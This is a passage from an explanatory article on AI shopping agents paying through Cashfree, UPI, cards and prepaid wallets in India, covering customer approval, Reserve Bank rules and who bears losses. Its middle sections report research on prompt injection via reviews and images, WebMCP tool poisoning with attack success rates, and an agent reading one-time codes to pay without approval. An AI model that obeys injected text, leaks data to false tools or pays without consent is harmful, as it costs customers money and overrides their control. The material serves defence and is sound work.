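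The UPI app also shows much less than the shop's order page. By entering the PIN, the customer agrees to pay ₹1,200 to the backpack shop, but the app doesn't show the colour or size the agent chose, so the customer has to check those first in the agent's chat or on the shop's website.

### Approving a card payment

For a card payment, the customer enters the card details or chooses a saved card. Cashfree saves a card as a payment token, a substitute for the real card number, according to its *Adding payments to your MCP app in 5 minutes*. The bank that issued the card then has to confirm that the customer is making the payment. It commonly does this through 3D Secure, the card networks' system for checking a cardholder's identity online.

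If the bank uses a one-time code, it sends the code to the customer's registered phone number. The code works for only one payment and soon expires. The customer types it into the bank's page or Cashfree's form. The bank checks that the code is correct and that the customer has enough money or credit, then approves the charge.

The customer usually types this code into the browser that the agent is using. A screenshot taken then could capture it, and a customer in a hurry might paste it into the chat and ask the agent to finish. An agent that can read the customer's text messages could fetch the code itself. If it also had access to a saved card, it could complete the payment without the customer's approval. Cashfree's secure frame keeps card details away from the AI model in a chat, but it can't prevent the agent from getting the code some other way.

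A passkey avoids most of these problems. It is a secret key stored on the customer's device, which the customer unlocks with a fingerprint, a face check or the device's PIN. The device uses the key to sign a message for this payment, and the key never appears on the page, so the agent has nothing to read or type in. Angel One's *Cashfree Payments Rolls Out In-Chat Payments to AI Apps* reports that Mastercard's passkeys replace one-time codes for card payments in Cashfree Here. Passkeys are harder to use when the agent's browser runs on a remote server, because the key is on the customer's device.

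For an agent that works only in a browser, the steps compare as follows:

| Step | What the agent can see or do | What it normally can't see or do |
|---|---|---|
| The UPI request appears | See the QR code and pass it to the customer | Move the money |
| The customer enters a UPI PIN | Wait for the page to change | See the UPI app, the PIN or the bank balance |
| The customer enters card details | Possibly see them in a screenshot | Read them from the page's code if they are in a separate secure frame |
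| The customer enters a one-time code | Possibly see it, or type it if the customer shares it | Get the code without access to the customer's messages |
| The customer uses a passkey | See that the page is waiting | Unlock the key |
| The bank responds | Read the result | Change the bank's decision |

### What the Reserve Bank requires

Most digital payments in India require at least two different proofs of the customer's identity. The Reserve Bank of India (2025) set out the current rules in its authentication directions of 25 September 2025. Banks and payment companies had to comply by 1 April 2026.

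A proof can be something the customer has, such as a phone, something they know, such as a PIN, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. Unless the customer pays with a physical card in person, at least one proof must be unique to the transaction. A one-time code meets this requirement. In a UPI payment, the PIN is the same every time, so the unique proof presumably comes from the registered phone.

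The two proofs must also be independent, so that getting one doesn't guarantee having the other. An agent with a saved card and access to the customer's text messages would undermine this, even though the bank would receive a correct code and have no obvious reason to reject the payment.

India already required two proofs before 2025, and most payment companies used text-message codes for the second. The new directions explicitly allow other methods. They also let banks ask for more proof when a payment looks risky, based on factors such as the customer's location, device and past behaviour. An agent running on a server in another country could easily trigger such a check when it uses a card.

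The Reserve Bank lists six exemptions from the two-proof rule:

- small contactless card payments
- recurring payments after the first, under its rules for e-mandates, which are standing permissions to take payments
- some prepaid instruments, such as those for public transport and gifts
- electronic road tolls
- small offline payments
- travel bookings on corporate cards

The exemption for recurring payments matters most for agents, because it lets a company collect later payments without the customer present. No exemption on the list mentions AI agents. The recurring payment exemption is also a poor fit for an agent that buys things as the customer needs them, because people mostly use recurring payments for subscriptions and bills.

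Purchases from foreign merchants fall outside the two-proof rule. From 1 October 2026, Indian card issuers must be able to check a one-off online payment to a foreign merchant if the merchant or its bank asks. If neither asks, an agent could pay with a stored card number and no further proof, so Indian customers may have less protection on these purchases.

If a customer loses money because a payment didn't follow the directions, the issuer must compensate them in full. The issuer is the company that holds the account the money came from. For an ordinary UPI payment, that is the customer's bank, not Cashfree.

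The Reserve Bank's separate rules for payment aggregators mostly concern the merchant's side of the payment. Cashfree has to check the merchants it accepts, keep their money in escrow and have a process for disputes. The aggregator rules don't replace the authentication rules, so Cashfree can't drop the second proof just because an agent filled in the page.

The Reserve Bank tightened its security rules for non-bank payment companies in November, partly in response to AI. *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities* (Kawale, 2026) reports that the new rules include annual audits of these companies' systems. The audits could uncover weaknesses in the software, but they don't establish what a customer has authorised an agent to do.

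### What Indian authorities have said about agents

NPCI has been developing a system for agents to pay through UPI, but the Reserve Bank hasn't yet approved it. Reuters reported on 1 September 2026 that the system would let agents make small payments without the customer approving each one (*India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

NPCI planned to launch this system, the Unified Agentic Protocol, at the Global Fintech Fest in Mumbai on 10 September, but late the night before it told the payments industry that the launch was on hold. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people who knew about the decision. They expected NPCI to spend the next few months on concerns such as protecting users and deciding who is liable when an agent misbehaves, and then to seek approval again.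 NPCI did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

The protocol would provide a common way to register agents, verify them and record what each customer has allowed them to do. UPI already checks the customer and the phone, but it was designed for people, so a bank may not be able to tell that an agent started a payment. If the agent spends too much, the bank would also need to know what limits the customer set.

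Reserve Bank Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. raised similar concerns in a December speech, reported in Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). He asked whether a customer who tells an AI assistant to analyse their monthly spending has also authorised it to buy things or move money. He also asked how a bank's monitoring could distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one an agent made with the customer's genuine credentials but against their intentions.

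With Checkout for Agents, a UPI customer approves each payment by entering a PIN, which answers Swaminathan's first question. The second question is harder to answer because a correct PIN doesn't show whether the agent described the purchase accurately.

### Giving approval in advance

With advance approval, the customer proves their identity when they set the limits, and the agent can then pay within those limits without asking again. India already has several ways to do this.

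UPI Autopay is the most familiar option because people use it for subscriptions. According to the payments company Adyen, the customer reviews the terms of the standing permission in their UPI app and enters their PIN, which also completes the first payment.

Pine Labs, another Indian payments company, has adapted standing permissions for agents. ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026) describes a system called P3P, in which the customer authorises payments once and the agent then chooses what to buy and pays for it. The first company to use it was Gullak, which sells digital gold. A Gullak customer can have an agent buy gold when the price reaches a chosen level, even while the customer is asleep.

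Pine Labs launched P3P in June, so companies were already selling advance approval on UPI before NPCI put its own protocol on hold.

UPI Reserve Pay lets a customer set money aside for several later payments. Suppose a customer approves a block of ₹3,000 for an online grocer by entering their UPI PIN. The money stays in the customer's bank account, but they can't spend it on anything else. If the agent then places orders for ₹900 and ₹1,100, the grocer can collect both without another PIN. That leaves ₹1,000, so an order for ₹1,200 would fail. When the block expires, the customer can freely spend the remaining money again.

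*India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) reports that banks limit these blocks to $105.44, presumably converted from ₹10,000, and 90 days. NPCI's planned protocol would build on Reserve Pay and could change both limits for agents.

It would also build on UPI Circle, which lets a customer share their UPI account with someone else, such as a relative. Google offered two versions when it added UPI Circle to Google Pay in 2024. In one, the account holder approves every payment. In the other, the second person can spend up to a monthly limit, which can be as high as ₹15,000. An agent could replace the second person in either version.

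The methods differ in where the money is kept and how much an agent could spend by mistake:

| Method | Where the money is kept | Most the agent could spend |
|---|---|---|
| UPI Autopay | The customer's bank account | The limit in the standing permission |
| UPI Reserve Pay | The customer's bank account, set aside | The amount in the block |
| UPI Circle with a monthly limit | The customer's bank account | The monthly limit, every month until the customer cancels it |
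| Cashfree Wallet | A prepaid wallet | The wallet balance, or the customer's limit if lower |

Cashfree announced Reserve Pay for its Agentic Payments product in October 2025, but its documentation for Cashfree Here still lists it as "coming soon". Merchants who want to use Reserve Pay should check that their Cashfree product supports it.

### Cashfree's prepaid wallet

Cashfree launched Cashfree Wallet, its own form of advance approval, on 24 November 2026, less than three weeks after Checkout for Agents. The wallet is a prepaid account that an agent can use to pay bills. The customer connects it to an agent they already use by confirming their mobile number with a one-time code. They then add money by UPI, card or net banking.

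For each task, the customer sets a maximum amount, a number of payments and an expiry date. Makhana Mornings' *Cashfree’s AI bill payments* (2026) describes the wallet as an invite-only test that covers electricity, broadband, gas and postpaid mobile bills. Customers receive an alert about each transaction and can withdraw the agent's permission. Cashfree is testing travel, food, groceries and online shopping, so a customer can't yet have an agent buy a backpack with the wallet.

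Business Standard reports that more than 100 developers of personal agents and bots had connected to the wallet at launch. They connect through Cashfree's MCP server, so unlike Checkout for Agents, the wallet doesn't need a payment page or a browser that supports WebMCP.

The agent never receives the customer's card, UPI or bank details, but it can spend the wallet balance. A customer who wants to pay one ₹1,500 bill would therefore be safer adding ₹1,500 than ₹8,000. The Reserve Bank of India's *Prepaid Payment Instruments* caps wallets with limited identity checks at ₹10,000. Cashfree could allow a higher balance for customers who complete the full checks.

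The launch reports don't explain how the wallet meets the two-proof rule when the agent pays a bill, though Cashfree may have a good answer. The exemption for prepaid instruments covers only certain types, including gifts and public transport. Cashfree's *Terms & Conditions* lists a gift wallet among its prepaid products, but money that customers load to pay their own bills probably doesn't count as a gift. A monthly electricity bill could qualify for the exemption for recurring payments, which requires two proofs for the first payment and none for later ones. A one-off bill payment fits that exemption less well.

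The wallet also makes Cashfree the issuer, which the Reserve Bank's directions define as the company that maintains the account the customer pays from, including a prepaid account. If a wallet payment broke the authentication rules and the customer lost money, Cashfree would have to compensate them, as the customer's bank would for an ordinary UPI payment.

### When a ₹2,000 limit isn't enough

A limit on the amount doesn't ensure that the agent pays the right bill. Makhana Mornings gives the example of a customer who lets an agent pay one electricity bill of up to ₹2,000 by Friday. The agent finds a bill for ₹1,850, but it belongs to the wrong meter.

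Suppose the customer owns two flats and receives the electricity bills for both by email. The bill for their own flat is ₹1,240. The other flat has a tenant, who pays the bill directly. On Thursday, the agent opens the tenant's bill by mistake. The wallet would make these checks:

- **Amount:** ₹1,850 is below the ₹2,000 limit.
- **Number of payments:** this is the first payment, and the customer allowed one.
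- **Expiry:** Thursday is before the Friday deadline.

The payment passes all three, although the customer would have refused it. The customer's own bill is still unpaid, and the agent has used its one permitted payment, so it can't correct the mistake without asking for permission again.

If the customer had approved the payment in a UPI app, they would probably have noticed that ₹1,850 was too much. But if the tenant's bill had been ₹1,260, the app would have shown the right electricity company and a believable amount, and the customer might well have entered the PIN. They would have needed to see the meter or account number to notice that the bill was the tenant's.

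A lower limit would help in some cases. A limit of ₹1,400 would have blocked the ₹1,850 bill, but it would also block a correct bill that went over ₹1,400 because the air conditioning was on during a hot month. A limit on the type of merchant wouldn't help, because both bills come from the same company. Cashfree's general system for prepaid wallets already supports limits by merchant type. In one of its examples, the customer can spend up to ₹2,000 a month from a meal wallet, and only at food merchants.

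The best solution for bills would be to tie the permission to one account number. The agent could then pay a higher bill for the customer's own flat, up to the spending limit, but not the tenant's bill. Makhana Mornings claims only that a spending limit can't replace such a check, not that Cashfree lacks one.

An agent can also compare a bill with earlier ones. Setu's *Beyond Automation* describes a bill-paying agent that uses money the customer has already set aside. If an electricity bill is usually ₹1,500 and rises to ₹4,000, the agent alerts the customer before paying. If the bill is usually ₹1,240 and rises to ₹1,850, the agent may or may not alert the customer, depending on how large a change it looks for.

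### What Cashfree means by approval

Cashfree promises on its product page that "No Payment Happens Without Your Customer's Approval". It also advertises there payment methods for which customers "approve once" and an agent pays later. Both statements can be true if approval includes permission the customer gave earlier.

Cashfree offers this kind of permission for UPI, cards and net banking. With a card, the customer can either set an amount in advance or approve each payment with a fingerprint or face check. With net banking, the customer authorises a transaction once in their bank's app, and the agent completes it as soon as a condition is met. For example, a customer might approve a flight purchase in the morning on the condition that the fare falls below ₹5,000, and the agent might pay that night.

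Cashfree says that every transaction carries a logged signal of the customer's approval. For the backpack, the signal would record a decision about one payment of ₹1,200. For the flight, it would have to refer back to what the customer agreed to in the morning. That record is useful in a dispute only if it includes the condition and the limit, so that somebody can check whether the agent followed them.

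The flight example also doesn't quite fit Cashfree's promise that the AI can't start a payment "on its own", because the agent pays when the fare drops, without further action from the customer. It would be clearer to say that the customer approves either each payment or the limits within which an agent can pay.

### Control and convenience

Per-payment approval gives the customer a final look at the payee and amount after the agent has finished. This matters most when the customer couldn't have known the details at the start. A customer looking for a backpack may not yet know the brand, the delivery charge or even the shop, and it would be hard to write limits that ruled out every bad choice. It also helps when a mistake would be expensive or difficult to reverse.

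The main drawback of requiring approval is that the customer has to be available. An agent can't buy gold at a target price overnight if it has to wait for a PIN, and a concert ticket could sell out while the customer is in a meeting. The time spent approving payments is a smaller problem. If each approval takes 20 seconds, eight grocery orders a month take less than three minutes. Customers who approve many small payments may also stop checking the details carefully.

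Advance approval works best when the customer can describe an acceptable payment precisely. A broadband bill has a known payee, a predictable amount and a due date, and paying it late may lead to a fee. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) suggests that automatic payments could particularly help elderly people, busy professionals and small business owners. In one of Seth's hypothetical examples, a customer lets an agent spend up to ₹2,000 a week on groceries, and the agent buys a cheaper product than the household normally uses. The customer might be pleased with the saving or annoyed by the substitution, and the agent cannot predict which from the spending limit.

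An agent with a ₹2,000 limit could make an average-sized UPI payment without asking the customer. UPI handled 24.51 billion payments worth ₹29.82 trillion in August 2026, according to NPCI figures that Seth quotes, which is an average of about ₹1,217 each.

Customers can combine the two, for example by letting an agent pay the usual broadband bill but requiring it to ask about any increase or new payee. They can also store their payment details and still make the final decision. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) describes a wallet in which the customer adds a card once but approves each purchase. This saves typing in the card number every time, which is probably the most tedious part of paying online.

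Draft Reserve Bank rules from 23 November may soon let customers set their own transaction limits and use a "Stop Switch" to block money from leaving their account (Business Standard, *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud*, 2026). Customers could also choose a trusted person to approve large transfers.

The draft rules are due to take effect on 1 July 2027. Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly* reports that the Stop Switch would not block recurring payments, so an agent's payments could continue after the customer used the switch if they counted as recurring. The switch might also not stop an agent from spending money already in a prepaid wallet, since that money has left the bank account. In both cases, the customer would need to cancel the agent's permission separately.

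## What can go wrong and who bears the loss

An AI agent can order the wrong thing by mistake or because somebody manipulated it. Customers can spot a wrong payee or total in their UPI app, but not a wrong size or a worse product at the same price. In India, a payment that customers approve with their PIN normally counts as authorised, so they usually have to seek a refund from the shop, not the bank.

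### Mistaken orders

Suppose a customer asks for a 30-litre backpack and the agent puts the 20-litre version in the cart. Both cost ₹1,200. W3C minutes from March 2026 record a decision that browsers should check an agent's inputs against the tool's schema. That check wouldn't catch the mistake, because 20 litres is a size the shop sells.

The payment would pass as genuine in Cashfree's fraud checks because a real customer would be paying a real shop, and the UPI app would show the expected name and amount. The app helps more when a mistake changes the total. If the agent ordered two backpacks, the customer would see ₹2,400 and could refuse to enter the PIN.

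Some mistakes come from badly named tools. In *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a presentation to the WebMCP group, Huang (2025) of Microsoft describes a shop with a tool called `finalizeCart`. A customer asks to see their final cart, and the agent calls the tool, which completes the purchase. The shop could blame the agent for misreading the name, and the agent's maker could blame the shop for choosing it. Huang leaves open who should be accountable and notes that this isn't really a security problem.

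Such a mistake is more serious with a saved card or a prepaid wallet than with UPI, because the agent might be able to spend the money without a PIN.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

An AI model reads the customer's request and the text of a web page as one stream, and it can't reliably tell which parts are instructions from the customer. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the page's text. A product review containing an instruction to buy a particular backpack would influence an agent while it was shopping, before it reached Cashfree's payment page.

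*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks in a simulated online shop, using two browser agents, NanoBrowser and Browser Use, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some of the 3,168 runs, the attacker changed the customer's own request. In the more realistic runs, where the attacker could change only things like reviews, ratings and product details, the attacks succeeded 42 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the agent and model.

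Agents bought the attacker's product 71 to 79 per cent of the time when it resembled the one the customer wanted, and about 30 per cent of the time when it was a different type of product. The attack disrupted the customer's original task in only 8 to 13 per cent of the runs with similar products. A customer who wanted a backpack would usually have received a different backpack from the one the agent would otherwise have chosen.

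Pictures can also mislead agents. In a small test, Wang and colleagues added false promotional claims to the photo of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi. Agents chose the pack 10 per cent of the time before the change and 77 per cent afterwards. Giving the pack a low rating reduced this to 23 per cent.

The models in these tests date from 2025, so newer ones may resist the same attacks better. But more capable agents may also encounter more attacks. Browser Use fell for one purchase attack in 71 per cent of full shopping tasks, but in 97 per cent when the researchers started it at the malicious text. Some of its apparent resistance came from failing to navigate to the text.

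*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks from real websites. The team, which includes Perplexity researchers, collected pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The final collection contains 32,187 real injections, with the surrounding pages rewritten to protect privacy.

Most of the real attacks were weak. They succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of 1,024 tasks when used unchanged, depending on the model. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each one up to 63 times, using feedback on why the previous attempt failed. The success rate rose to 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5, and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five models. A real attacker would probably need their own copy of the agent to get feedback this detailed. The researchers did not run this test on some of the newest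 models, including GPT-6 Astra.

The two strongest models were better at resisting attacks that required them to change something, such as a file or a message. The revised attacks succeeded 8 per cent of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29 per cent against GPT-5.5. When the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, the rates were 41 and 81 per cent. A false answer can still cost a shopper money, because a customer who trusts the agent's recommendation may buy an overpriced backpack without the attacker controlling the purchase.

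WebMCP's restrictions keep one website from calling another's tools without permission, but an agent can still carry a malicious instruction from one site to another. In its *security privacy questionnaire*, the WebMCP group acknowledges this risk, argues that it exists with or without WebMCP, and says the draft's section on the risk is still marked "TODO".

A customer who is asked to approve the payment can catch an injection that sends the money to a different business. However, the UPI app may show a company's registered name, which the customer might not recognise even in an honest purchase. Cashfree's fraud checks might stop a payment to a suspicious merchant, but there is little to flag in a payment to an ordinary shop whose product the agent was tricked into choosing.

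### Tools with false descriptions

A dishonest shop can describe a tool falsely, or put instructions for the agent in the description. *MCPTox* (2025) calls the second attack "tool poisoning" when it happens with MCP. The instructions can influence the agent before any tool runs, because the agent reads the descriptions while planning.

An honest shop can have the same problem if an attacker takes over code that the shop loads from another company, such as an advertising script. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested this situation with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents had four tasks, one of which was to read a cart, apply a discount code and check out. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the false tool and sent it data from the task. The averages across the models and tasks were:

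| What the attacker did | Attack succeeded | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Put a false tool in place before the real one loaded | 100% | 17% |
| Replaced a real tool during the visit | 94% | 18% |
| Added a tool with a misleading description | 59% | 81% |
| Hid the misleading text in a very long description | 36% | 85% |
| Combined several methods | 61% | 85% |

Replacing a real tool nearly always worked, but it usually broke the task, so a customer would probably notice. Misleading descriptions worked less often but were harder to notice, because the agent typically sent data to the attacker and then finished the task as normal.

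The simpler misleading description worked 78 per cent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 38 per cent on Claude. The very long description did not work on Claude in any of 40 runs, but it worked on Gemini 72 per cent of the time. When the false tool had a neutral name and description, none of the models used it.

Attackers can also misuse the hint that marks a tool as read-only. In one test, adding this hint to a false tool with an official-sounding name was enough for the attack to succeed 87 per cent of the time. In another, a false tool marked as read-only succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. The two tests used different tool names and tasks, so the hint's effect probably depends on what else the agent sees.

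Lee and colleagues also tried two defences. One rejected any tool that had the same name as an existing tool but came from a different origin. The other limited the data that agents could send to outside companies' tools. Each defence stopped all the attacks it targeted. The agents still called the false tools in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker.

The first defence may be harder to use in practice because a script that a shop includes in its page normally runs with the shop's own origin, so the browser would also have to track which script registered each tool. The experiment used a substitute for Chrome's version of WebMCP and only simulated the origin checks, so it doesn't show how well either the attacks or the defences would work in Chrome.

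A misleading tool can harm customers without taking their money. Huang describes a clothing shop whose search tool asks for the customer's age, location and pregnancy status as well as their dress size. An agent that knows the answers might supply them. Requiring the customer to approve payment can't prevent this, because the shop gets the information before any payment.

The customer has more protection on the payment itself. If a dishonest shop describes a backpack as costing ₹1,200 but creates an order for ₹1,800, the UPI app will show ₹1,800. Repeated complaints could also lead Cashfree to investigate the shop. Neither safeguard shows the customer whether a backpack described as waterproof actually is.

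### Approving without checking

The customer's approval protects them only if they read what they are approving. A busy customer may see a familiar shop and a plausible amount and enter the PIN without opening the order.

Studies of people supervising agents suggest that oversight helps but is difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested dark patterns, which are website designs meant to push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and 13 participants said they had to guess why the agent made its choices.

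Asking for confirmation at the end didn't solve this. Participants were frustrated when an agent chose between several good options by itself and asked them only before placing the order. One participant wanted to see the top three choices first. A customer buying the backpack could then compare sizes and brands before deciding whether to pay. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly notes that human oversight can let people express their preferences as well as correct errors.

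People may also fail to notice that they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, which found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. The researchers then observed 36 people working with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that was easy to miss. Buying the wrong backpack at the right price is a mistake of the last kind. But buying a backpack is much simpler than checking code, so we can't infer from the study how often shoppers would miss the mistake.

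More approval requests won't necessarily help. W3C minutes from December 2025 show the WebMCP group discussing how to avoid asking users twice, once on the website and once through the agent. A UPI purchase could add a third request on the phone. If all three show only "Pay ₹1,200?", customers may learn to approve them without reading. It would be better for the agent to show the product, size, delivery address and total once, and leave the UPI app to confirm the payment.

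The group also discussed how malicious websites could abuse the browser's approval box. If a website can supply some of the box's text, it might make a purchase sound harmless, and customers may trust that text because the browser displays it.

### Security work on WebMCP

The WebMCP group was still working out the main threats a few months before Cashfree's launch. According to W3C's *14 webmachinelearning minutes* (2026), when the group met in May 2026 it had no draft threat model, which is a structured account of who might attack a system and how. By 20 August, a draft existed and W3C security groups had discussed WebMCP twice, but the official privacy review had not produced a response.

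In its questionnaire, the group says the draft has no binding rules against misusing tools for sensitive actions such as purchases. It considers this risk common to all such tools, not specific to WebMCP. The hints that mark actions as consequential or read-only offer little protection against a dishonest shop, which could set them however it liked.

Another W3C group, the AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, was more critical. Early in 2026, it objected that users had no visible sign that a page offered tools to their agent, whereas a website must ask before using their camera. It also found nothing in the draft to defend against prompt injection beyond the browser's normal separation of websites.

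Google leaves much of the protection to the companies that make agents. In its June guidance, it warns that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model, so it recommends defences outside it. An agent should visit only websites relevant to the task, reject very long tool results and ask the user to confirm actions. It should also assume that a tool changes something unless the tool's description or hints clearly say otherwise. That exception is risky because Lee and colleagues found that both descriptions and hints could mislead agents.

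Google also suggests having a second AI model, called a critic, compare each planned action with the customer's request. The critic usually doesn't see the web page, so text on the page can't easily manipulate it. It could notice that the customer asked for a 30-litre backpack and the agent chose a 20-litre one. It would probably miss that a malicious review had steered the agent to a worse 30-litre backpack, because the purchase would still match the request.

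Software that scans pages for prompt injection can help, but it also raises false alarms. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra was the best general-purpose model for this task, but it wrongly flagged about 14 per cent of harmless pages when reading their HTML. If the errors were independent, an agent that read 20 harmless pages would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at that rate. A small model trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent, which would reduce the chance to about 24 per cent.

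A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. Across the 15 models tested as agents, 74 per cent of the injections that a model followed were ones it had flagged as attacks in a separate test. An agent's maker therefore needs to run a detector and block malicious text before the agent acts, instead of relying on the agent to ignore it.

### Refunds for a wrong order

When the WebMCP group first published its list of security risks, Jones (2025) objected that an agent could order goods with a customer's credit card and leave the customer with the bill. Jones expected neither the shop nor the agent's maker to pay. This is a reasonable fear in India when the mistake is an honest one.

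India has no settled rule on who pays when a customer's AI agent makes a mistake. Liability was one of the concerns behind the decision to put NPCI's agent payment protocol on hold. Until regulators or courts address the question, customers have to rely on the ordinary rules for shopping and payments.

If the agent ordered a 20-litre backpack and the shop delivered one, the shop did what it was asked. The customer can return the backpack if the shop's policy allows it, but may have to pay for the return delivery. Indian law doesn't give online shoppers a general right to return goods because they chose badly.

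The customer has a stronger claim if the shop was at fault. India's Consumer Protection (E-Commerce) Rules, 2020, bar sellers from refusing refunds for goods that are defective or differ from what they advertised. A false tool description could arguably count as advertising, even though only the agent read it. The customer would need evidence of what the agent read, so it would help if agents kept a record of the tool's replies.

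Cashfree normally sends a refund to the account or card the customer used, but the merchant pays for it. Cashfree's mark on an agent's payment would be of little use in a dispute over what the agent bought, because it doesn't record what the customer asked the agent to buy.

A claim against the agent's maker is less certain. The company's terms may limit what it has to pay. A customer who paid for the agent could argue under India's Consumer Protection Act, 2019 that the service was deficient, but the Act excludes services provided free of charge, so it might not protect someone using a free agent.

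### Card disputes and UPI complaints

If the shop never delivers the backpack or sends something very different from what it sold, a customer who paid by card can ask the bank that issued the card for a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. The shop can contest the chargeback with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery. If the customer wins, the shop usually bears the loss.

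A chargeback is unlikely to succeed if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Claiming that a card payment was fraudulent is also harder if someone entered the correct one-time code, because the bank will treat that as evidence that the cardholder approved the payment.

Customers can also start a UPI complaint in their UPI app. This process works best for technical failures. If money leaves the customer's account but the shop never receives confirmation, the Reserve Bank's 2019 rules require an automatic reversal within five days, and compensation of ₹100 a day after that. If the agent pays twice and both payments succeed, the customer normally has to ask the shop to refund one.

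Customers can also complain to their bank. If the bank rejects the complaint or doesn't reply within 30 days, they can take it to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman for free. In a case of fraud, they should immediately contact the bank and the national cybercrime helpline, 1930. Cashfree may still be holding the money in escrow, and stopping it there is much easier than recovering it from a dishonest merchant.

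### When the bank has to pay

The Reserve Bank's 2017 rules limit how much bank customers can lose through unauthorised electronic payments. The limits depend on who was at fault and how quickly the customer reports the payment after the bank notifies them of it:

| What happened | The most the customer can lose |
|---|---|
| The bank was at fault | Nothing |
| Neither the bank nor the customer was at fault, and the customer reported it within three working days | Nothing |
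| The same, reported after four to seven working days | The payment or a cap of ₹5,000 to ₹25,000, whichever is lower |
| The same, reported later | Depends on the bank's policy |
| The customer was negligent, for example by sharing a PIN | Everything taken before they reported it |

For an ordinary savings account, the cap in the third row is ₹10,000. The bank has to prove that the customer was liable, and it must provisionally return the money within ten working days of the report. In February 2026, the Reserve Bank announced plans to revise these rules and to pay victims of small frauds up to ₹25,000 in compensation, so customers should check which terms apply when they make a claim.

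A payment that the customer approved with their own PIN would not normally count as unauthorised under the 2017 rules. The customer agreed to send ₹1,200 to the backpack shop, and the bank sent it. The same is true if the agent chose the wrong size, and probably also if a malicious review influenced its choice. A planned scheme for small frauds would help such customers only if it covered payments they were tricked into approving.

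The position is different if someone else used the PIN without permission. But a customer who gave an agent their PIN or one-time code could have to bear the loss, because the bank may treat sharing it as negligence. The 2017 rules were written with people in mind, and it isn't clear whether a bank would treat a trusted agent differently from a stranger on the phone.

Liability is harder to settle when the customer has approved spending in advance. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend up to ₹2,000, and a prompt injection makes it spend ₹1,850 on something the customer never wanted. The bank could argue that the customer authorised the payment because it was within their limit. The customer could reply that they approved a particular purchase, not anything under ₹2,000, and a record of the original instruction would strengthen their case. The customer would have a much clearer claim if the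 agent spent ₹2,500, because they never approved that amount.

In 2019, the Reserve Bank extended similar liability limits to prepaid wallets issued by non-bank companies. If the payment came from a Cashfree Wallet, Cashfree itself would therefore have to decide whether the customer had authorised it.
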